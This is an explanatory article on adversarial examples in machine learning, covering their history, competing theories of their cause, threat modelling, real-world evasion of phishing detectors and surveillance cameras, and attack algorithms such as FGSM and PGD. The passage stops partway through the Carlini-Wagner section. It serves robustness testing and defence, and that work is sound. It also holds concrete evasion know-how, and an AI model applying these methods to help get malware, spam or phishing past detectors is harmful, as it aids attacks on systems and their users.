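# Adversarial examples as stress tests of machine learning systems and as tools of attack

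## What adversarial examples are and how testers and attackers use them

An adversarial example is an input deliberately built or altered so that a machine learning system gives a wrong output. The best-known cases are photographs. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named these inputs in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They changed the pixels of ordinary pictures by amounts too small to notice, and AlexNet, then a leading image-recognition network, labelled the altered pictures in their published sample "ostrich". The same idea applies to emails, malicious files, sound recordings and laser measurements. Engineers build adversarial examples to find a system's weaknesses before release. Attackers can use them to get spam past a filter or to make a car's software report a vehicle that is not there.

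### Classifiers, losses and gradients

Most of the research concerns classifiers, programs that assign each input to one of a fixed list of classes. The classifier receives an image as a list of numbers, the red, green and blue values of each pixel. A picture from CIFAR-10, a standard test collection of tiny colour images in ten classes, has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers, which researchers usually scale to lie between 0 and 1. A neural network uses its parameters, a large set of adjustable numbers, to turn these values into a probability for each class, and outputs the class with the highest probability.

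Training sets the network's parameters. The developer chooses a loss function, which is large when the network gives the correct class a low probability and close to zero when it gives that class a high one. The training program then repeatedly adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on a set of labelled examples. It finds the direction of each adjustment from the gradient, a list of how steeply the loss changes with each parameter.

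A tester or attacker can instead hold the parameters fixed and take the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. This gradient has one entry for each pixel value, showing how fast the loss would rise if that value increased slightly. They can then use the gradient to change the image in ways that increase the loss until the network fails. Many attack algorithms build on this step.

### The formal definition and the size of a change

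Suppose that an input $x$ has the correct class $c^*$, and write $p(c \mid x)$ for the probability that the network gives to class $c$. In the notation of Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, an attack looks for a perturbation $\delta$ that meets two conditions:

$$\arg\max_{c}\; p(c \mid x+\delta) \neq c^* \quad \text{and} \quad \|\delta\|_p \leq \epsilon$$

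The left-hand condition requires a wrong answer, and the right-hand one limits the size of the change to $\epsilon$, the perturbation budget. Without a budget, anyone could satisfy the definition by replacing every pixel, turning a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog. The budget is a proxy for the real requirement, that a person would still give the original answer.

Researchers mostly measure the size of a change to an image in one of two ways. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value. Under a budget of 8/255, the most common choice for CIFAR-10, every value in the image can change, but none by more than 8 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. The L2 norm is straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Changing all 3,072 values by the full 8/255 gives an L2 distance of about 1.74 from the original. Switching just three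 values from 0 to 1 gives almost the same L2 distance but far exceeds the L-infinity budget. A test result therefore holds only for the norm and budget the tester chose.

Szegedy and colleagues had instead fixed the wrong class they wanted and searched for the smallest L2 change that would produce it, which measures the distance to the nearest failure. A fixed budget is used to measure robust accuracy, the share of test inputs for which no perturbation within the budget succeeds. Testers can't try every perturbation within the budget, so they run a set of strong attacks and count the inputs on which all of them fail. As Salvatore and colleagues point out, this count can only overstate the true robust accuracy, because a better attack may remain undiscovered.

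### Kinds of attack

In an untargeted attack, the attacker tries to make the model output any wrong class, while in a targeted attack the attacker picks the class in advance, such as "ostrich". Most work on neural networks uses "targeted" in this sense, but *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of the field, reserves the word for attacks on particular inputs or users and calls errors that produce a chosen class "specific".

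Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has the whole model, including its parameters, and can compute the gradient exactly. A black-box attacker has only the model's outputs, or works on a surrogate model and hopes the attack also works on the real one (a transfer attack). Biggio and Roli object to the claim that black-box attackers know nothing. Someone attacking an animal classifier knows that it was trained on pictures of animals and takes pixels as input.

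The kind of error an attack causes matters a good deal for systems that detect objects. A hiding attack makes the system miss an object that is there. In an early case, Szegedy and colleagues altered photographs of cars so that a car classifier no longer recognised them. An appearing attack makes the system detect an object that isn't there. In traffic, a hiding attack might lead to a collision, and an appearing attack to an emergency stop on an open road.

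All of these attacks change only the input to a finished model. Poisoning, which has its own tests and defences, changes the training data instead. Graham-Cumming (2006), in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, measured one such attack on a spam filter that retrained itself on every message it sorted. He fed it 341,700 junk messages, each with a single made-up word as its text, which diluted the weight of every genuine spam word in the filter's records. Detection of real spam fell from 99.80% to under 97%.

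### From spam filters to neural networks

Biggio and Roli date the start of the field to 2004, with work on spam. That year, *Adversarial Classification*, by Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, described spam filtering as a game in which the spammer alters messages in response to the filter and the filter's designer responds in turn. Many papers date the field to 2014, when the results on image recognition became widely known, but Biggio and Roli call this a misconception.

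Most filters of the time scored a message by adding up a fixed weight for each word. A spammer who knew which words had the most favourable weights could append them to a message. Lowd and Meek measured how many words this took against two filters they had trained on Hotmail messages (*Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, 2005). Adding random dictionary words made a message look more like spam, presumably because spammers were already using them. Words common in ordinary English text but rare in spam worked much better, and adding 150 or fewer got half of the blocked spam through. An attacker who could send test messages to the filter needed only 30.

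Classifiers with more complicated scoring rules had no such list of good words, but in 2013 Biggio, Corona and colleagues showed in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* how to attack them by following the gradient of the score, within a maximum distance from the original input. Their main experiment attacked software that detects malicious PDF files by counting keywords. Removing content from such a file tends to break it, so they allowed the attacker only to add keywords, and they measured distance by the number added. A linear classifier missed almost every malicious file after 5 to 10 additions. An attacker who had no access to the classifier, and trained a surrogate classifier on 100 files instead, did only slightly worse.

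In this experiment, neural networks at first seemed much safer because the attack was weak. Their score hardly changed over large regions, so the attack had almost no gradient to follow. When the researchers added a term that pulled each malicious file towards known harmless ones, the attack worked far more often on the neural networks too.

Szegedy and colleagues reported their results on deep networks in December of the same year. They compared adversarial changes with random noise on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. With noise so heavy that the digits were hardly readable, a classifier was still right 51% of the time, while adversarial changes about a sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero. They also found that adversarial examples could transfer, meaning that examples built against one network caused errors in another. Examples built against one small network caused a 20.3%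 error rate in another with a different number of units, while stronger random noise caused no errors in it. Transfer also occurred between networks trained on separate halves of the data, so the failures could not be accidents of a single training run.

A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed an explanation for adversarial examples and a method of generating them that needs only one gradient calculation per image. Researchers have since extended the idea to sound, text and physical objects. According to the survey by Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, attention has recently shifted from small numerical changes to manipulating large language models, for instance with prompts that get around their safety rules.

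### Why adversarial examples exist

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they are too close to linear. The early guess had been nearly the reverse, that the networks are too irregular, with pockets of error scattered between the training examples. Suppose a classifier multiplies each of $n$ input values by a weight and adds up the results, and an attacker may change each value by at most $\epsilon$. To raise the score as much as possible, the attacker increases each value that has a positive weight by $\epsilon$ and decreases each value that has a negative weight by $\epsilon$. The score then rises by $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight, so if $\epsilon$ and $m$ stay fixed, the change in score grows in proportion to $n$.

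A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Changing each by 1/255, the smallest step that an ordinary image file can record, moves the score by about 590 times the average weight if every change pushes the score in the same direction. If the signs of the changes are random, they mostly cancel, and the typical shift is only about 1.5 times the average weight when the weights are similar in size. This is why a calculated change does much more harm than random noise of the same size.

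Deep networks are nonlinear, but designers favour components that behave linearly over wide ranges because they make the networks easier to train. If the explanation is right, a perturbation derived from a linear approximation should cause errors in these networks, and Goodfellow and colleagues found that it did. With a budget of 0.25, one gradient step made a neural network misclassify 89.4% of MNIST digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. The error rate of a linear classifier that distinguished 3s from 7s rose from 1.6% to 99%. These results establish that near-linear behaviour is enough to produce adversarial examples. They do not rule out other causes, and they give little information about what the damaging directions correspond to in the data.

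In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) define a feature as any function of the input, and call it useful if it correlates with the correct label. A useful feature is robust if the correlation survives the worst perturbation an attacker is allowed to make, and non-robust if such a perturbation can reverse it. Because training optimizes only for accuracy, a network will learn non-robust features, including patterns that people do not perceive, along with robust ones.

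The main experiment in "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" trained a network on images that look mislabelled to a person. The researchers took each CIFAR-10 training image, chose another class at random, perturbed the image slightly until a standard network assigned it to that class, and relabelled it to match. A picture of a dog might now be labelled "cat". A new network trained on these images scored 63.3% on ordinary, correctly labelled pictures, where guessing would give 10%. Even when the new labels followed a fixed rule, so that the visible content consistently pointed to the wrong class, the score was 43.7%. The perturbations must therefore have carried information about the classes. This also explains why adversarial examples made for one network often fool another, since networks that learn from similar data tend to pick up similar non-robust features, meaning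 patterns that help predict the class but that a small perturbation can change.

The finding has held up, though its scope has narrowed. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the experiment and obtained 62.0% and 33.4%. But they also identified a class of "adversarial bugs", which are weaknesses specific to one trained model. To find them, they trained four more copies of the attacked network from different random starting points and checked whether the adversarial input also changed the copies' combined output. At a budget of 3/255, about 40% of the successful attacks on a standard network barely affected the copies, compared with 0.2% at 8/255. A tester using a very small budget may therefore be measuring quirks of one model, while a larger budget mostly exposes weaknesses that would remain after retraining from a new starting point.

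*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether non-robust features should count as useful. Part of the dispute concerns a second experiment, in which Ilyas and colleagues used ordinary training on a dataset restricted to robust features and obtained a fairly robust network. When Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment, the resulting network had a robust accuracy of 2.0% at a perturbation budget of 8/255, against 61.6% for the network that had supplied the features. They attribute the gap to the return of non-robust features.

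Newer proposals focus on the network rather than the data. Salvatore and colleagues examined the set of images that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence. For a standard CIFAR-10 network, this set extends in about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions, while by the same measure real photographs of one class vary in roughly 10. A set that extends in nearly every dimension lies close to every image, whatever the image shows. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional sets were also more robust, as the theory predicts. However, this is a correlation, and the causal argument rests on a simplified geometrical model.

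Another proposed explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than its internal representation has dimensions, so that changing one concept disturbs others. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, found that superposition is enough to create the vulnerability in small synthetic models. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) adds experiments on ResNet18, a modest image network, and concludes that superposition is at least one cause. These explanations are compatible, since near-linearity accounts for how tiny changes add up and non-robust features account for why so many adversarial examples transfer between models.

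### One search, two aims

A tester and an attacker can run the same algorithm. Biggio and colleagues designed theirs for testers. Before any real attack, a system's designer was meant to simulate attackers with increasing knowledge and freedom to alter the input, and see how fast performance declined.

A tester sets a limit on the perturbation and wants to find every failure within that limit across a representative set of inputs. Any missed failure makes the reported robust accuracy too high. An attacker can choose the input as well as the perturbation, and can stop at the first success. If robust accuracy is 95%, one test input in twenty still fails, and an attacker may need only one such input.

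Attackers also do not have to stay within the tester's limit on the size of a change. In the model of Dalvi and colleagues, a spammer alters a message only while the gain from fooling the filter exceeds the cost of the change, and never so much that the message stops selling the product. An attacker may therefore use a large, obvious change that the test excluded, and may ignore thousands of failures that the test found if exploiting them is not profitable.

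Graham-Cumming presented attacks on a spam filter at a spam conference at MIT in 2004. Adding random words got 0.04% of his modified messages past the filter, which would look like near-perfect protection in a table of test results. He then used a hidden image link to learn which messages had arrived, and trained a second filter on that feedback. After sending 10,000 messages to a single user, he had a small set of words that could get a spam message through. He still judged the attack impractical, and blocking remote images in email cuts off the feedback it depends on.

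## Deciding which attackers to test against

Before running an attack, a tester has to decide which attacker to imitate. The choice determines which changes to the input the test allows, how many attempts the simulated attacker gets and what counts as success. Security engineers record it in a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. A robust accuracy of 95% is of little use to a car maker or a bank unless they know which attackers the test simulated.

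### Writing a threat model

Threat models in machine learning research usually have four parts, which *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) lists as the attacker's goal, knowledge, capabilities and strategy. When planning a test, it helps to divide capabilities into means of access, allowed changes, budget and need to stay unnoticed. The tester can choose the strategy, meaning the attack method, after settling the rest.

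The attacker's goal should be defined as an event in the world, such as a car failing to stop at a junction, because few attackers care about a classifier's label for its own sake. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) suggest also checking whether the attacker could cause the event more easily without making the model err. If so, a test with adversarial examples may miss the main danger to that system.

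The entry for knowledge has to cover the whole system, not just the model. Most systems process an input before the model receives it, for instance by shrinking a photograph, and an attacker who has every parameter of the model may still know nothing about this step. "White-box" and "black-box" are too coarse for such cases. Apruzzese and colleagues found that a white-box attacker has the training data in some papers but not in others. They recommend stating whether the attacker's knowledge of each component is perfect, limited or zero.

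Access means what the attacker can submit and what comes back. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry. Only 4.1% said that outsiders could both submit inputs and inspect the model, as a white-box attack requires, while 34.6% reported the conditions for attacks that don't require access to the model. About 16% of respondents allowed fewer than 100 queries, another 16% or so allowed any number, and 4.8% allowed between 100 and 1,000. About a fifth skipped the question about query limits. Eight of the eleven published black-box attacks in the paper's comparison needed between 100 and 1,000 queries, the range that few respondents reported.

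Even an attacker who can submit inputs may learn little from the response. At Facebook, a spammer's post must pass four layers of checks, which look for automation, illegitimate accounts, abnormal behaviour and, in the last layer, forbidden content. A blocked spammer typically can't tell which layer caught the post, and so has no clear signal to guide the next attempt.

Gilmer and colleagues sort the allowed changes into five classes, from the tightest limit to none at all:

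- Indistinguishable perturbation. The attacker receives a particular input and may change it only in ways that nobody can see.
- Content-preserving perturbation. The attacker may change a particular input visibly as long as the content survives. People who illegally stream a boxing match crop the picture or film a television screen, and their viewers put up with it.
- Non-suspicious input. The attacker may make any input that seems ordinary, such as a disguise that gets a banned person past both a camera and a guard.
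- Content-constrained input. Any input will do if it carries its payload, as with spam that still advertises or malware that still runs.
- Unconstrained input. Someone trying to unlock a stolen phone that uses face recognition can show it anything.

The attacker's budget, which is separate from the perturbation budget, covers money, time, skill and attempts, and counting only one of these can mislead. In a 2021 competition that Apruzzese and colleagues analysed, contestants altered ten phishing pages (fake websites that steal passwords) so that seven detectors would accept them. Four teams succeeded completely, with 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries. The winners, two scientists from the security company Kaspersky, used the fewest queries but finished on the last of the 42 days, while a contestant working alone finished on day 12 with 608. The winners spent part of their time waiting to see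 what their rivals would do, so the dates exaggerate the difference in effort. The team that used 9,982 queries had automated them and probably did the least work.

Whether the attacker must stay unnoticed depends on what the people watching want. Viewers of a pirated match want the attacker to succeed, but the target of a phishing page does not. Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) asked whether pages that fool phishing detectors also fool people, and Yuan's dissertation reports that users were more likely to notice the altered pages that contained typos. A change that helps a page evade the detector can therefore make it fool fewer people.

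The right test also depends on whether the attacker can study the finished model and adapt to it. If the attacker's method does not depend on the model, the defender can collect examples of the attack and train on them. If the attacker can adapt, no fixed collection of examples is enough, and the tester has to simulate the adaptation.

### A car's camera and a voice assistant

Suppose that one tester works on a camera that reads road signs for a driver-assistance system, and another on a voice assistant in a home. They might fill in the entries like this:

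| | Driver-assistance camera | Voice assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The car drives past a stop sign without stopping | The assistant unlocks a door or places an order |
| Knowledge | Everything, if the code is public; otherwise only how such systems generally work | How speech recognition generally works |
| Means of access | The roadside, and a car of the same model for practice | Any sound that reaches the microphone, and an identical device for practice |
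| Allowed changes | Anything on or near the sign that works at changing distances, angles and light levels | Any sound that a loudspeaker can play |
| Budget | A few days' work and cheap materials | Many attempts on the attacker's own device, few in the victim's home |
| Need to stay unnoticed | Until the target car has passed | Only while someone is within earshot |

For the camera, how much knowledge to assume the attacker has depends on the product. OpenPilot, a driver-assistance system, has public source code, so its tester should assume a white-box attacker. A proprietary system is more likely to face transfer attacks.

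The entry for allowed changes has larger consequences. An attacker at the roadside has no reason to keep the change small. Gilmer and colleagues point out that the attacker could put a bag over the stop sign or knock it over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works on every car, at any angle and in any light. Wind also blows signs down, so cars have to cope with missing ones. The tester should therefore start with covered and missing signs and observe what the whole car does. A subtler alteration can stay in place longer, because a road crew will replace a fallen sign but may leave one that people can still read. A second round of tests should therefore use signs that people read correctly but the car's vision system misclassifies, however visible the alteration.

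The threat model for the voice assistant depends on whether anyone is listening. Hiding an attack in an advertisement or a voicemail makes sense only if someone in the room would react to an open command and the assistant acts without confirming the order aloud. In an empty room, the attacker could play a plain recording of the command. Robustness to disguised sounds would not stop that, but a check on who is speaking might. The tester therefore needs two threat models, one allowing any sound for the empty room and one allowing only non-suspicious sound for the occupied room.

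### Attacks outside the laboratory

Records of real attacks can show which entries are realistic. The most detailed records concern phishing. Apruzzese and colleagues examined the July 2022 logs of a security company's detector, which analyses screenshots of web pages. That month it processed hundreds of thousands of pages and marked 9,174 as uncertain. Two of the researchers reviewed about half of these pages, stopping when they had found 100 possible adversarial examples. The phishers had altered the company's name in its logo on 25 of the 100 pages, blurred the logo on 23 and cropped it on 20, while 16 pages had no company name. Many pages combined several tricks. These changes look handmade, and phishers have used such distortions against text-recognition software for decades.

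Spam and piracy follow the same pattern. Spammers misspell the words that filters look for, or put their text into images they build from scratch. Pirates have hidden whole films inside 360-degree videos to get them past copyright filters. Gilmer and colleagues describe attacks of this kind as widespread, but they give examples rather than counts. Incident databases add little evidence. In August 2022, the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, held more than 1,600 reports. A search for "evasion" returned two reports, and a search for "adversarial machine learning" returned six.

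Optimised patterns have since appeared outside the laboratory, though in privacy projects rather than crimes. In August 2026 the security researcher Bill Swearingen drove a Toyota Yaris wrapped in patterned vinyl past a Flock camera. Flock's licence plate readers also identify vehicles by features such as make, colour and damage. Carscoops' *A Hacker Wrapped A Toyota* reports his account that the camera saw the car but did not classify it as one, which would make this a hiding attack. Cluley's *An "invisible" car?* (2026) says the pattern came from a reinforcement learning model, a program that learns by trial and error, after 31 million tests. Begeek's *Le camouflage qui brouille les caméras de surveillance* (2026) reports that Swearingen tested against eleven open-source algorithms, which suggests a transfer attack from surrogate models.

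The evidence in August was one public demonstration at the hacking conference Def Con, and a fuller account in September reported weaker results. Carscoops' *You Can Hide From Flock's Cameras* (2026) describes tests that Swearingen's project ran with Donut Media, a YouTube channel. The camera identified the unwrapped Yaris as a vehicle with more than 90% confidence, and Swearingen said it saves no photograph below 75%. With the pattern on the body alone, the camera still detected the car, and at some moments the pattern seemed to have no effect. The camera failed to trigger only after the team also covered the windows. This blocked the driver's view, and the pattern would also make the car easy for people to remember.

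Other people are trying cheaper or less conspicuous methods. *Fighting Flock* (Schappert, 2026) reports attempts ranging from physical barriers to AI-generated patterns. The journalist Benn Jordan has shown a clear sticker that leaves a number plate readable to people but interferes with plate-reading software. 404 Media's *This Digital Camouflage Shirt Confuses AI Powered Surveillance Cameras* describes a shirt that Simon Weckert made in Berlin after police installed object-recognition cameras outside a subway stop. The evidence for both the sticker and the shirt is press coverage.

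In autumn 2026 a man in Denver repeatedly stopped Waymo's driverless taxis by pulling his Toyota Corolla in front of them and boxing them in with traffic cones, and he threw eggs at them. The cars stayed where they were because they treat cones as the edge of an area they must not enter, so he did not have to fool them. *Man has trapped Waymos in cones and egged them 30+ times* (Police1, 2026) reports 30+ incidents. The count is Waymo's own, according to the French report *Un homme s'est lancé à la poursuite des Waymo à Denver*, and the company has asked for a prosecution. A police report describes the incidents, so the case is better documented than the car wrap. *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that the district attorney's office declined to press charges because it saw no damage, while a company representative put the cost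 at roughly $2,000.

The cones in Denver were real, and the software responded to them as its designers intended, so even a perfect cone detector would have left the taxis stranded. The man also did not need any optimisation, since earlier protesters had already disabled driverless cars by placing cones on their hoods. A tester can find this weakness only by starting from the attacker's goal, a car that cannot move, and looking for the easiest way to achieve it.

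### The dispute over small perturbations

Cases like these support an argument that Gilmer and colleagues made in 2018. They counted well over fifty recent papers on defences in which the attacker is given a random input and may change it only by a small amount, as measured by a norm. They looked for a real product whose attackers would need the change to be invisible, and found no compelling example. An attacker might prefer a subtle change but could use a cruder one or start from a different input. Norms are also a poor measure of visibility. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel is hardly noticeable, but it is a large change by any of the usual norms.

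They then examined the crimes that other papers had used to motivate their research. Altering a number plate so that it is misread only leads to a human review of the photograph, so a driver would do better to obscure the plate with something that looks like mud. Specially patterned glasses might fool a face recognition system at a guarded entrance, but a good prosthetic disguise would fool the guard as well. Cheque fraud already works without any attack on the machine that reads the amount.

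A defence that holds within a small perturbation budget can still fail against simple changes outside it. In one experiment, researchers took a defence for MNIST digits that had withstood many attempts to break it within its L-infinity budget, and changed only background pixels, leaving the digit clear. The defence failed on every image. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle required no knowledge of the model and caused an error within six attempts half the time.

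Apruzzese and colleagues also considered how attackers find the changes they make. They concluded that the tricks on the phishing pages were cheap, effective and unlikely to come from gradient calculations. They also reviewed the 88 papers on attacks and defences in machine learning published at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Of these, 63% tested on images, only 5% considered malware, phishing or intrusion detection, and 27% never mentioned costs. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats that there is no concrete evidence that anyone has used gradients to get past a network intrusion detector, but it cites Apruzzese for this, so it is not independent confirmation.

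Tests based on past attackers may leave a system open to new ones. According to *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), a defence has to hold against attacks that nobody has developed yet. A proof that no change within the perturbation budget can alter the output meets this standard, because it holds whether the attacker uses gradients, random search or any other method. But it doesn't cover changes larger than the tester allowed for, such as a bag over a stop sign or the altered backgrounds in the MNIST experiment.

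Ian Goodfellow, one of Gilmer's co-authors, disagreed on a related point in the same paper. The others had described a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits ordinary inputs and waits for a natural mistake. Many defences make such mistakes more common, so his colleagues argued that these defences make a system less secure. Goodfellow answered that the number of errors matters less for security than whether an attacker can easily find them, repeat them and transfer them to other models. Errors found by a single gradient step are extremely rare among all possible inputs but easy to exploit. How much ordinary accuracy to give up should then depend on how often attackers appear. In one comparison, a defence was worth the lost accuracy only if at least 7.1% of inputs came from attackers using the tested method.

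Attackers can also optimise without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) responds to the objection that real attackers don't compute gradients by assuming that they would run much the same search, trying random changes and keeping the best. *Practical Attacks on Machine Learning* (2022) notes that optimised attacks can run automatically and at scale. Swearingen's 31 million tests show that one determined person can now do this. Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, said in 2022 that the expensive part for criminals was engineering a tool that produces varied attacks with no obvious common marks, rather than the optimisation itself. If Berlin is right, criminals could take up optimised attacks quickly once someone has built such a tool.

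Poor detection could also explain why the records contain so few optimised attacks. Apruzzese and colleagues concede that they cannot prove how a phisher made a given page without asking the phisher. Their sample also came entirely from pages the detector was uncertain about. Adversarial examples often cause confident errors, as Goodfellow and colleagues found on MNIST, and the sample would have missed any page the detector confidently accepted. The phishing data are good evidence that simple tricks are common and often work, but weak evidence that nobody uses optimised attacks.

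### What practitioners fear and test for

Surveys up to 2022, collected by Apruzzese and colleagues, suggest that most practitioners have given these attacks little thought. Most of the 28 companies that Kumar and colleagues surveyed in 2020 did not know how to respond to questions about attacks on machine learning, and the companies' main worry was poisoning. In 2021 Boenisch and colleagues reported that many developers had never considered the security of their models. That year Sun and colleagues found that 41% of mobile apps with machine learning did not protect the model at all. A third of the developers whom Bieringer and colleagues interviewed in 2022 felt insecure about the subject. In an earlier study, Grosse's group asked hundreds of practitioners about countermeasures, and the general response was "Why do so?"

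In the 2023 survey by Grosse and colleagues, respondents' knowledge of AI security had no influence on how much access they gave outsiders. These surveys are three to six years old, and they cover attitudes and access more than which tests companies run.

Low concern about adversarial examples can still be reasonable if other threats do more harm. Apruzzese and colleagues propose that designers rank attacks by likelihood, judging this by comparing the attacker's likely gain with the attacker's costs. The designer then simulates the attack to estimate the damage, and adopts a countermeasure if its cost is acceptable for that level of risk. For a driverless taxi, cones in the road are very likely and do little damage each time. An alteration that makes a whole fleet miss a stop sign is much less likely, but it could kill people, so it is worth testing even if no criminal has ever tried it.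 Invisible changes to individual pixels would rank lower, because they require access to the data inside the car, and anyone with that access has simpler ways to cause a crash.

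## Generating adversarial inputs for the test

A tester who has written a threat model still needs an algorithm to search for failures within it. The choice of algorithm depends mainly on how much access the tester has to the model being tested. Companies that test their own products usually have full access. They should use it even if they expect attackers to have less, because a search with more information should find at least as many failures.

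### A linear example

Consider a classifier that multiplies each of 1,000 input values by a weight and adds the results. A positive total means "stop sign" and a negative total means "no stop sign". Every weight is either 0.1 or −0.1. One picture of a stop sign scores 0.6, and the perturbation budget allows each value to change by at most 0.01.

To lower the score, the attacker subtracts 0.01 from every value with a positive weight and adds 0.01 to every value with a negative weight. Each change lowers the score by 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, so together they lower it by

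$$1{,}000 \times 0.01 \times 0.1 = 1.0$$

The score falls from 0.6 to −0.4, and the classifier no longer reports a stop sign.

Now suppose a coin toss decides the direction of each change. About half the changes raise the score by 0.001 and the rest lower it by 0.001, so they mostly cancel. The typical shift is $\sqrt{1{,}000} \times 0.001$, or about 0.03, which leaves the score near 0.57 or 0.63. Flipping the answer would take a shift 19 times the typical size, which random noise practically never produces.

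Changing each value by 0.006, less than the full budget, is enough to bring the score down to zero. The fast gradient sign method and projected gradient descent search for any failure within a fixed budget, while the Carlini-Wagner attack searches for the smallest change that causes one.

### The fast gradient sign method

In the linear example, the gradient of the score is simply the list of weights, and the attacker only used the sign of each one. The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues does the same with a neural network:

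$$x' = x + \epsilon \,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the original input, $y$ its correct label, $\theta$ the network's parameters and $L$ the loss. The tester runs the network forward to obtain the loss and backward to obtain its gradient, then moves every input value by $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss. For a targeted attack, the tester replaces $y$ with the desired wrong class and subtracts the step to make that class more likely.

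The fast gradient sign method needs one forward and one backward pass per input, so a tester can run it on a whole test set in little more time than an ordinary accuracy test takes. For a linear classifier with two classes, no other perturbation within the same L-infinity limit increases the loss more. In a deep network, the gradient at the original image describes the loss only close to that image, and the best direction may change farther away. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that, along straight lines from an input, networks are less linear in the direction the method chooses than in random directions. This result counts against the simplest version of Goodfellow's explanation, in which the network is linear all the way to the adversarial example. It is also a reason to recalculate the gradient during the attack.

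The method is especially poor at reaching a chosen class. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, tested it with a randomly chosen target class and the budget that worked best for each image. It reached the target for 51% of CIFAR-10 images but only 2% of images from ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes. The guide *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) advises testers never to rely on the method alone, since Goodfellow and colleagues designed it to demonstrate near-linearity rather than to measure robustness.

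### Projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent, usually shortened to PGD, takes many small steps and recalculates the gradient after each one. Kurakin and colleagues had already repeated the fast gradient sign step in this way. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, started the search from random points and made PGD the usual test of robust accuracy. Each step has the form

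$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha \,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ is the projection, which returns the input to the allowed range whenever a step leaves it. The attack runs as follows:

1. Choose a random starting point within the budget around the original input.
2. Calculate the gradient at the current point and move each value by $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss.
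3. Project the result back into the allowed range.
4. Repeat the last two steps a fixed number of times, and record a success if the network gives a wrong answer at any point.
5. Start again from another random point if no step has succeeded.

Under an L-infinity budget, projection works on each value separately. Suppose a pixel value starts at 0.50, the budget is 0.03 and the step size is 0.01. Three upward steps take it to 0.53. A fourth would take it to 0.54, so the projection returns it to 0.53. The tester must also keep every value between 0 and 1, or the result is no longer an image. Under an L2 budget, the projection shrinks the whole perturbation until its length equals the budget.

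Restarts matter because the loss has many local peaks, and a search that climbs uphill may stop at one where the network is still right. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The peaks lay far apart but had very similar losses, and none stood far above the others. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find much higher ones. But a slightly higher loss can be enough to turn a correct answer into a wrong one, as their results on MNIST digits suggest. The network in this test had learned from adversarial examples during training, and the budget was 0.3:

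| Attack | Gradient calculations per digit | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 98.8% |
| Fast gradient sign method | 1 | 95.6% |
| PGD, 40 steps, 1 start | 40 | 93.2% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 1 start | 100 | 91.8% |
| PGD, 40 steps, 20 starts | 800 | 90.4% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 20 starts | 2,000 | 89.3% |

The strongest attack in the table takes 2,000 times as much computation as the weakest and lowers the measured accuracy by a further 6.3 percentage points, to 89.3%. That figure was still too high, because attacks by other researchers later reduced the same network's accuracy to 88.13%. The extra steps made a bigger difference on CIFAR-10, where the budget was 8/255. A network trained in the same way scored 56.1% against the fast gradient sign method, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty.

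Extra steps and extra restarts do not always strengthen an attack equally. In *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019), raising the number of steps to 100 lowered a network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 only from 57.4% to 57.2%. When Marius Mosbach, an outside evaluator, attacked the network with 100 steps and 1,000 restarts, accuracy fell to 52.9%. He used only 1,000 images, so the choice of images could account for part of this drop. Still, a tester who had added only steps would have concluded that further searching would barely lower accuracy.

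### The Carlini-Wagner attack

Carlini and Wagner's attack looks for the smallest change that makes the network output a chosen class $t$. It combines two aims, a small change and a wrong answer, in a single quantity to minimize:

$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot f(x+\delta)$$

$$f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\Big)$$

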